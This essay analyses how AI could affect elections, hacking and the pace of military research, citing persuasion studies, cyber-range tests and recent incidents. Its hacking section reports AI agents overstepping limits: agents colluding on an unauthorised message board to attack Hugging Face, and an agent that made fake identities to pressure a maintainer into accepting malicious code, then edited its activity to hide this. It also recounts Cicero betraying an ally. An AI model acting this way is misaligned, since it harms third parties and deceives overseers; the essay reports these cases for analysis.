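Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 percentage points. If 8 per cent of voters had talked to a chatbot just before that election, and every chatbot had argued for his opponent, the result could have changed. The same conversations a month earlier would probably not have been enough. Most elections are less close, and changing their results would take something like the conditions in the lower two rows of the table.

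*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University which found that people who consult chatbots about an election ask for facts, such as its date, much more often than for a judgement. This makes it hard for chatbots to persuade them. A campaign that wants a real conversation has to find voters and hold their attention, and AI does little to make that cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with a fixed budget would therefore persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people with AI, which is useful but much less than one would expect from labour that costs almost nothing.

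Rival parties' chatbots would also offset each other. If one party's chatbots reached 8 per cent of voters and the other's equally good chatbots reached 6 per cent, only the difference of 2 percentage points would count, and the margin would move by 0.1 points. AI could even decide an election without upsetting the balance between parties, provided the loser could buy the same tools and win the next one. To upset that balance, one side would need an advantage that the other couldn't copy.

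### What recent elections suggest

Campaigns have usually had small effects. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. In early 2025, Bales thought it plausible that disinformation campaigns had so far had little impact on election outcomes, though he expected this could change.

Campaigns used much more AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026. They and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Many of the advertisements were deliberately absurd, including one that showed several Democrats in ancient Greek costume inside a Trojan horse. Strategists from both parties thought the advertisements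 had not been pivotal or memorable. The losses and the strategists' opinions are weak evidence that the advertisements didn't sway voters, since nobody knows how the losing candidates would have done without them.

In the 2025 experiments, conversation with an AI model moved people's opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a message written by the same model. Some campaigns have begun to try such conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, mostly to find out what they care about but sometimes to change their minds. At 5,000 a day, a campaign could reach 150,000 different people in a month, or 3 per cent of an electorate of five million. Many would presumably stop replying long before the 14 minutes that people spent in the experiments.

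Trust in elections could suffer even if AI doesn't change how people vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests from October 2026 in which 13.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline or a required step. Anthropic, whose Claude did worst on voting questions, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly used a programming interface. The testers replied that Claude's ordinary website had given comparable results. Bode and Groome describe a Princeton audit with somewhat better results, in which most kinds of answer were about 92 to 95 per cent accurate.

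Election officials told researchers that they worry about AI-generated content undermining public trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset. About 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. That figure doesn't measure how many people deepfakes fooled. But losers need to accept that they lost, and believing that fakes decided the election could make them less willing to, even if that belief is false.

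### Assistants that people use every day

Much of this reassurance comes from treating AI as a better kind of advertisement. Advertisements have to interrupt people, whereas people choose to use an assistant. Someone who has relied on one at work for months may trust it and will keep using it, so whoever controls the assistant doesn't have to pay for that person's attention.

If a company or government slanted a popular assistant, a much weaker effect would be enough. A shift of half a point among 49 per cent of voters would change the margin by about 0.5 points, slightly more than a shift of 2.5 points among 8 per cent. Rival parties couldn't cancel the effect by buying equal time, because they would have no access to the assistant's settings. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that even if every campaign could use the best models, the developers could tilt contests by deciding which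 positions their models will argue for.

The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two other AI models rated the answers for political slant. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that about a week after the election, a similar group asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for based on a priority such as the cost of childcare, and it named one candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers. These results are all preliminary.

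A Yale study of about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly gives a rather different impression. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that 36 per cent of them asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The most likely reason the studies differ is that the Yale participants talked freely over several turns, while the Princeton team sent a fixed list of questions. An assistant that avoids advice in reply to a single question may still give it later in a conversation.

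So far, assistants seem to be agreeing with users more than converting them, and a slant towards each user's own party gives neither party an obvious advantage. The Princeton audit is also mildly reassuring about deliberate manipulation. If 160 volunteers are enough to detect a tenth of a point, outsiders have a good chance of catching a crude slant in a widely used assistant, provided they ask about the right subjects. A company caught manipulating users would risk losing them to a competitor, but a government that controlled every assistant in its country would have less reason to fear being caught.

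### Opponents who respond

A persuasive conversation is only one step in a campaign. Someone also has to decide whom to approach, what to offer them and what to do when the other side reacts. The best-known test of this in AI is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players represent the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players need allies, but they negotiate in private and reveal their written moves all at once, so they cannot be sure their allies will keep their word.

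In 2022, researchers at Meta entered a system called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games with 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do, partly from what they had written, and chose moves accordingly. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest. However, Peter Park of MIT and his colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there.

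Cicero shows that a system no better than a strong human player of Diplomacy can combine planning with negotiation, and betray an ally when the plan calls for it. Winning an election is much harder than winning Diplomacy, which has fixed rules, a known list of players and a score, and which Cicero's developers could simulate a huge number of times. A political opponent can go to court, change the subject or find a new candidate, and a party learns only every few years whether its strategy worked. Today's models write far better than Cicero did, but they still do worst where success is hard to check, as METR found with research. Both sides can also use the same AI strategists, so skill at strategy seems less likely than control of an assistant to give one party a lasting lead.

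### Deceiving one person

Someone who wants a password, a signature or a secret may need to fool only one person, so cheap labour is much more useful to them than to someone trying to shift average opinion. If a deception works on one official in a hundred, trying it on 300 officials gives a 95 per cent chance of fooling at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A human con artist would need months to prepare 300 convincing approaches, while copies of an AI could prepare them all at once. Getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle, since officials have to read their messages.

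Bales notes that language models can already help with phishing, which means sending messages that falsely appear to come from a trusted source. The persuasion experiments are only indirect evidence about this. They suggest that people are poor at noticing false claims in a fluent conversation, but the participants had no particular reason to check, whereas an official who receives a request for money or access does. Participants were also talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage may not extend to competing with people whom the listener already knows and trusts. An impostor gets around this by pretending to be one of those people, or by spending months earning the listener's trust, as someone did with fake identities to win over the maintainer of a widely used piece of software.

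Institutions have old defences against this kind of deception. A bank can require two signatures for a large payment, and an official can ring back on a number they already have. If a deception has to fool two people, and has a one in a hundred chance of fooling each, it will succeed on average once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who tries 300 such pairs has about a 3 per cent chance of fooling at least one pair. These figures assume that the two people judge the request independently. If both ask the same AI assistant whether it looks genuine, an error that misleads one of them will probably mislead the other.

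## Hacking and the contest between attackers and defenders

An attacker can get into a computer network by tricking an official into giving away a password or by exploiting a flaw in the network's software. Once inside, the attacker still has to reach something worth stealing or damaging.

The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how hackers stole personal information about 147 million people from the American credit agency Equifax in 2017. They got into its customer complaints site through a flaw in common web software. The software's makers had published a fix, but Equifax hadn't installed it on that site. From there the hackers moved to other parts of the network and found usernames and passwords that gave them access to still more of it. They downloaded the information over four months.

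Most of these steps are skilled computer work: searching programs for mistakes, working out how to exploit them, making sense of an unfamiliar network and deciding what to try next. AI can speed up all of this work. It helps less where an attacker has to wait. A spy who wants to read a ministry's messages for a year has to stay hidden that long, however quickly they broke in.

Expert hackers are scarce, which protects organisations with weak defences. A small hospital may never have faced a skilled attacker, because the few there are can find richer targets. Cheap AI hackers would remove that protection, but the hospital and its suppliers could also use AI to defend themselves.

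### A race to find the same flaws

A simple formula shows how quickly an organisation has to react:

flaws open at once = flaws found per month × months until patched

Suppose people find 10 flaws a month in a company's software, and the company takes a month to patch each one. At any time, 10 known flaws are unpatched. If AI raises the number found to 100 a month, 100 will be unpatched at any time. To bring that back down to 10, the company would have to patch each flaw in three days, a tenth of the time it takes now.

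In the formula, a flaw is dangerous from the moment anybody finds it. A friendly researcher who keeps it secret until a fix is ready shortens the dangerous period but doesn't eliminate it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong, then look for organisations that haven't installed it.

Patching faster only keeps up with discoveries. Defenders could do better than that because a program contains a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into searching. They were interested in zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. In their model a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and whatever the defenders find is no longer any use to an attacker. On average,

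zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that make the same effort, the formula gives these results.

| Flaws found by each side | Zero days left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

While both sides are finding few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so extra effort by both gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Once defenders have found more than half, attackers mostly rediscover flaws that have already been fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. A small army has to leave gaps along its border where an invader can mass troops, but a large enough army can cover the whole border.

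Defenders are still at risk in the later stage, because an attacker may need only one zero day. When each side has found 90 flaws, the attacker still has nine that the defender has missed, as many as when each had found 10. Defenders therefore have to get through a dangerous middle period and then find nearly all the flaws.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but companies release new software all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced them. AI speeds up writing software as well as checking it, so this condition may not hold.

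Another assumption probably makes the model too pessimistic. If both sides search with similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case where equal effort led both sides to exactly the same flaws, attackers would have no zero days.

The model's most serious omission is the work of fixing flaws. Its defenders neutralise a flaw by finding it, but somebody has to write the fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Some hospital equipment runs on software that its maker no longer supports. Finding every flaw in that software would do little good unless the hospital could replace or disconnect the equipment.

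### What AI has done in test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI models can hack in two ways. It gives them separate puzzles that each need one or two skills, and it has them attempt a whole attack on simulated networks called "cyber ranges".

AISI uses the puzzles to calculate a time horizon like METR's, but for 80 per cent success instead of 50. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

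It is hard to say how much better, because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited how much text the models could read and write on each puzzle so that it could compare them fairly. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

The ranges test something closer to a real attack. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three attempts out of ten and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model soon succeeded in six out of ten, and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten. But AISI had given the models a foothold in both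 networks and planted weaknesses for them to find. Nobody defended the networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

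The models had to do their own research to get in. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 an attempt, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attacks of this difficulty, which is more work than most criminal gangs could hire people to do.

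Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also switched off one of Windows' own defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Most importantly, the network had automated protection but no human or AI to investigate alarms and remove the intruder.

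AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

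### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions. The attacks succeeded against only a few targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic, but it fits the human-level argument well, since the AI was an unreliable hacker, useful mainly because it could work on many targets at once.

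A year later such attacks seem to have become more common. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers had connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools so the models could plan steps, look at the results and try again. Some victims suffered outages or lost control of systems. The NCSC said the weaknesses were not new and the tools did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

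The most disruptive British case that officials have linked to AI began on 27 November 2026, when the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, took down online services after an attack. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the "speed and nature" of the activity as evidence that AI had enabled it. This evidence is weak, because ordinary automated tools are also fast and investigators had not named a culprit or a method. The Canadian government and the European Commission had also recently suffered attacks that The Jakarta Post describes as AI-assisted.

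AI agents have also attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

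Later that month AISI had its own incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

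These agents were only trying to pass a test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. A reader of Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) pointed out that AISI's prompt also included the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Still, some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive people.

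AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Its security team noticed only because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, so a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer.

### The defenders' head start

Developers can give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a new model before attackers can. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), Anthropic claimed that Mythos was too powerful for general release. Its Project Glasswing programme instead gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software.

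The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model. Safeguards on a commercial model may slow them down, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

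OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. The open models it tested were cheaper to run. An attempt at a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with the leading open model, GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

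A few months is long enough to install a patch but far too short to replace an old payment system. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the British Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives some evidence of what defenders can do in that time. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI to search their published code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some were already known and under control, but others were new and critical. One could have let an outsider run commands on a machine that supported a major government service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that any had been exploited.

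In the trial, the AI proposed possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and the real ones then had to join the normal queue for repairs. In terms of the patching formula, AI had greatly increased the number of flaws found but had done less to shorten the time until someone patched them. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. If a hundred flaws a month each stayed open for six hours, an average of fewer than one would be open at any time.

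Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine code that outsiders can't see, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. AISI also found that models could trace a weakness that took five separate steps to exploit and that its engineers thought routine checks would probably have missed. However, the government trial found that many models do about equally well at checking code if people organise the work properly. This helps departments with small budgets, but it also means that an attacker may not need the best model.

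### Why breaking in is not the same as winning

So far the evidence suggests AI is making break-ins easier. Upsetting the balance between states would take much more, such as the wonder weapon Mitre described, which would deliver a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the rival unable to retaliate in cyberspace.

History offers little support for such a strike. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that hacking is more like the work of undercover agents than like bombing, because hackers and agents both depend on secretly turning the victim's own systems against the victim. Attackers want speed (a short time between starting work and causing an effect), intensity (severe damage to many targets), and control over what happens. Maschmeyer argues that gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others, because learning an unfamiliar system and staying hidden inside it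 take time and effort.

Russian attacks on Ukraine illustrate the trade-off. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but power returned within hours. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was much faster and more destructive. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft, which Russia presumably did not want to damage. Maschmeyer studied five major disruptive operations in the conflict and concluded that they gave Russia little strategic benefit. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, he expects the strategic value of such operations to remain modest.

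Writers disagree about how far the trade-off limits hackers. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's judgement ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can indeed use hacking in many situations, but that it becomes less effective as the goal becomes more urgent and important. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that American operations are slow because of an organisation that grew out of a patient intelligence agency, not because of the technology. If that is right, a state could speed up its attacks by reorganising, with or without AI.

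Most of this experience also comes from before AI could do much hacking. If attacks are slow partly because people need months to understand a network, AI could let an attacker move faster without losing control. Suppose a state needs hidden access to 50 enemy networks on the same day, and each break-in has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each month. If preparation takes six months, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). If AI cuts preparation to a week, the chance rises to about 88 per cent.

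However, intruders who hurry tend to be easier to detect. If working at that speed raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent a month for each break-in, the chance of keeping all 50 hidden would fall back to about 6 per cent. A victim who notices the intruder can cancel stolen passwords, patch the flaw and remove the malicious software, as Maschmeyer explains in a summary for Lawfare. A disabling strike therefore depends on whether AI can work fast without being noticed. Zero Energy couldn't show whether it can, because nobody was watching the network.

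Staying hidden wouldn't be enough either. If the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of disabling each network, the chance of disabling all 50 would be only about 8 per cent, and one surviving network might be able to retaliate. These calculations assume that the networks fail independently. If all 50 ran the same flawed program, or relied on the same AI to guard them, an attacker who found one weakness might be able to break into them all. A state can reduce that danger by using different systems and keeping some offline.

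Even a perfect strike of this kind would only remove the rival's ability to retaliate by hacking. The rival could still use missiles, sanctions or troops, unless the attacker had also disabled its nuclear command systems, which are a much harder target.

A criminal gang can try thousands of organisations, collect money from whichever ones it gets into and ignore the failures. Unlike a state planning a first strike, it doesn't need to hit a particular target on a particular day, so the trade-off between speed, intensity and control restrains it less. The protection that weakly defended organisations get from the scarcity of hackers therefore looks more fragile than the balance between well-prepared states.

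Losing that protection could be very expensive without being catastrophic. The attack on the British benefits department locked people out of online services for days, but much of the disruption came from the department shutting down its own systems, which ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* describes as a precaution. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says regular payments continued and staff could handle urgent cases by telephone. The department later restored the main benefits website. Similar attacks on many essential services at once would be much harder to cope with, because the services would all need the same small group of specialists to recover, and some, such as electricity, have no backup comparable to handling cases by telephone.

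## Faster research and what slows it down

Besides hacking existing technology, copies of an AI could do much of the work that scientists and engineers do to improve it. A country that developed better missiles or sensors much faster than its rival might upset the balance between them before the rival could respond. How likely this is depends on how much of the development time is spent thinking rather than building, testing and waiting.

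### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. They measure progress by productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. At the recent growth rate of about 1.25 per cent a year, productivity would be about 3.5 times as high after a century.

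The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI's capacity for research, on the paper's figures, grows 25-fold a year, or 600 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But suppose AI comes to do as much research as all of the roughly ten million human researchers. Even if its contribution then grew only fivefold a year, it would do the work of 50 million researchers a year later and 250 million the year after that.

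Progress would speed up by less than research effort, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects. On their assumptions, making technology advance ten times as fast would take about 21.5 times as much research effort. Keeping up that pace for ten years as discoveries got harder would require effort to grow by a further 40 per cent a year, which is another 29-fold increase and brings the total to about 620-fold. In their cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, which would increase it about ten million times.

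Research also needs experiments and equipment. To allow for these, the authors raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves plenty of room, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the allowance is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that extra researchers find less and less to do because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They accept that their case is then no longer clear.

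To illustrate such a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

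If everything had sped up equally, people would also have thought and negotiated ten times as fast, and history would have been the same but shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trouble because AI would speed up some things much more than others. People can't learn or reach agreement ten times as fast, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. A government with a four-year term would face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also suggest imagining that technology advanced as it really did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

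This is a good reason to expect governments to respond badly to fast technical change. But slow institutions can also hold back the change itself. The defence ministry that has too little time to think about a rival's new weapon also has to pay for its own new weapons, test them and train people to use them.

### How slow steps limit the total

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter:

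overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of a project's time spent on work AI can do, and k is how many times faster AI does it. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If AI does 80 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only 4.8 times as fast. For the project to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do about 91 per cent of the work 100 times as fast.

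| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For most projects, the number of steps AI can do therefore matters more than how fast it does them. Suppose a country needs ten years to develop a weapon, and AI speeds up the design work 100-fold but doesn't help with anything else.

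| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0.04 |
| Testing | 3 | 3 |
| Manufacture | 2 | 2 |
| Training the people who will use it | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.04 |

With these invented numbers, the country gets its weapon only 1.7 times as fast, and an AI that could design it instantly would save just two more weeks. Real programmes can save some time by overlapping the stages. For example, a factory can start production before testing ends, though it may then have to rebuild what it has made.

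MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields. If mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation advanced quickly enough, the world could still make a century's progress in a decade, even if particle physics and medicine made none. That may be true of an economy, but a weapon can't be used until the part that takes longest is ready. A new submarine could take nearly as long to build as it does now, even if productivity tripled in ten years.

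However, developers can choose projects with few slow steps. An army that improves the software in missiles it already owns doesn't need a new factory, and may need little new training. Faster research is therefore likely to change some weapons much sooner than others.

### Mathematics, biology and software

Mathematics has almost no slow steps. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased system proved that a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen.

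International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a system that checks every step. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, as many as one person would work in 440 years of full-time employment.

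When OpenAI announced the proof, nobody had verified it independently, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from it because the 166-page manuscript was so hard to follow, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, said that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft, but engineers can't get that from a proof nobody understands. People had also done much of the groundwork, and Martin Hairer, another mathematician, said everyone had expected this famous problem to be solved next.

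The proof is still strong evidence that many AI researchers can work together on one hard problem, at least when a computer can check the answer. Some military problems may be similar. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) considers the search for a faster way to factorise large numbers, which could break some widely used codes. Generous and colleagues estimate that six human experts might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea. AI agents could produce and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an attempt, the AI would be better value even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work.

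Generous and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory call this "scientific strip-mining". It works only if checking an idea takes as little effort as having it. Another of their examples, detecting undersea vehicles, seems much less suitable. A computer can test a factoring method in seconds, whereas a navy eventually has to test a new detection method on a submarine at sea.

Biology has more slow steps than mathematics, although AI has already removed some. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. In materials science, they cite nearly 400,000 new stable compounds found by AI, which would have taken people about 160 years at the earlier rate of about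 2,500 a year. Most of these compounds are only predictions, so somebody still has to make them and find uses for them.

It can be hard to tell what AI contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported a Copenhagen research group's claim that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery depended on years of human work and is poor evidence that AI can replace that work.

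AI has sped up the writing of code much more than the release of finished software. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. The bottleneck formula also gives a 30 per cent rise if writing code takes up about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Other explanations are possible. For example, programmers may use some of the extra code to improve products without releasing new ones. But if software has slow steps like these, most weapons will have more, because they also have to be manufactured.

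### Submarines and warheads

Military hardware is near the other extreme from mathematics. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If technology elsewhere advanced ten times as fast as it does now, it would make 110 years' worth of ordinary progress in the eleven years it takes to build the submarine.

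Defence planners have to guess what rivals will be able to do decades from now. Generous and his colleagues think AI will make such guesses much less reliable, because science will speed up but submarine construction won't. A rival might discover how to defeat a weapon long before its owner could modify it, and it isn't clear, they add, whether any modification would protect existing systems once AI finds their weaknesses. They suggest preparing a wide range of other weapons, but admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

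The rival faces delays too. If its discovery requires a new fleet or thousands of new missiles, it will need years to build them, and the defender will have some of that time to respond. The danger is greater if the discovery works on equipment the rival already has. For example, a new way of breaking codes could be useful the same day. The authors knew of no AI breakthrough by November 2025 that could undermine American military superiority, but they warn that a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

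### The case that adoption sets the pace

The best-known argument against sudden change is that even finished inventions take decades to transform a society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. But they distinguish inventing better AI models from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products.

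Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came once they rearranged their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently. They had to find out what worked by trial and error, industry by industry.

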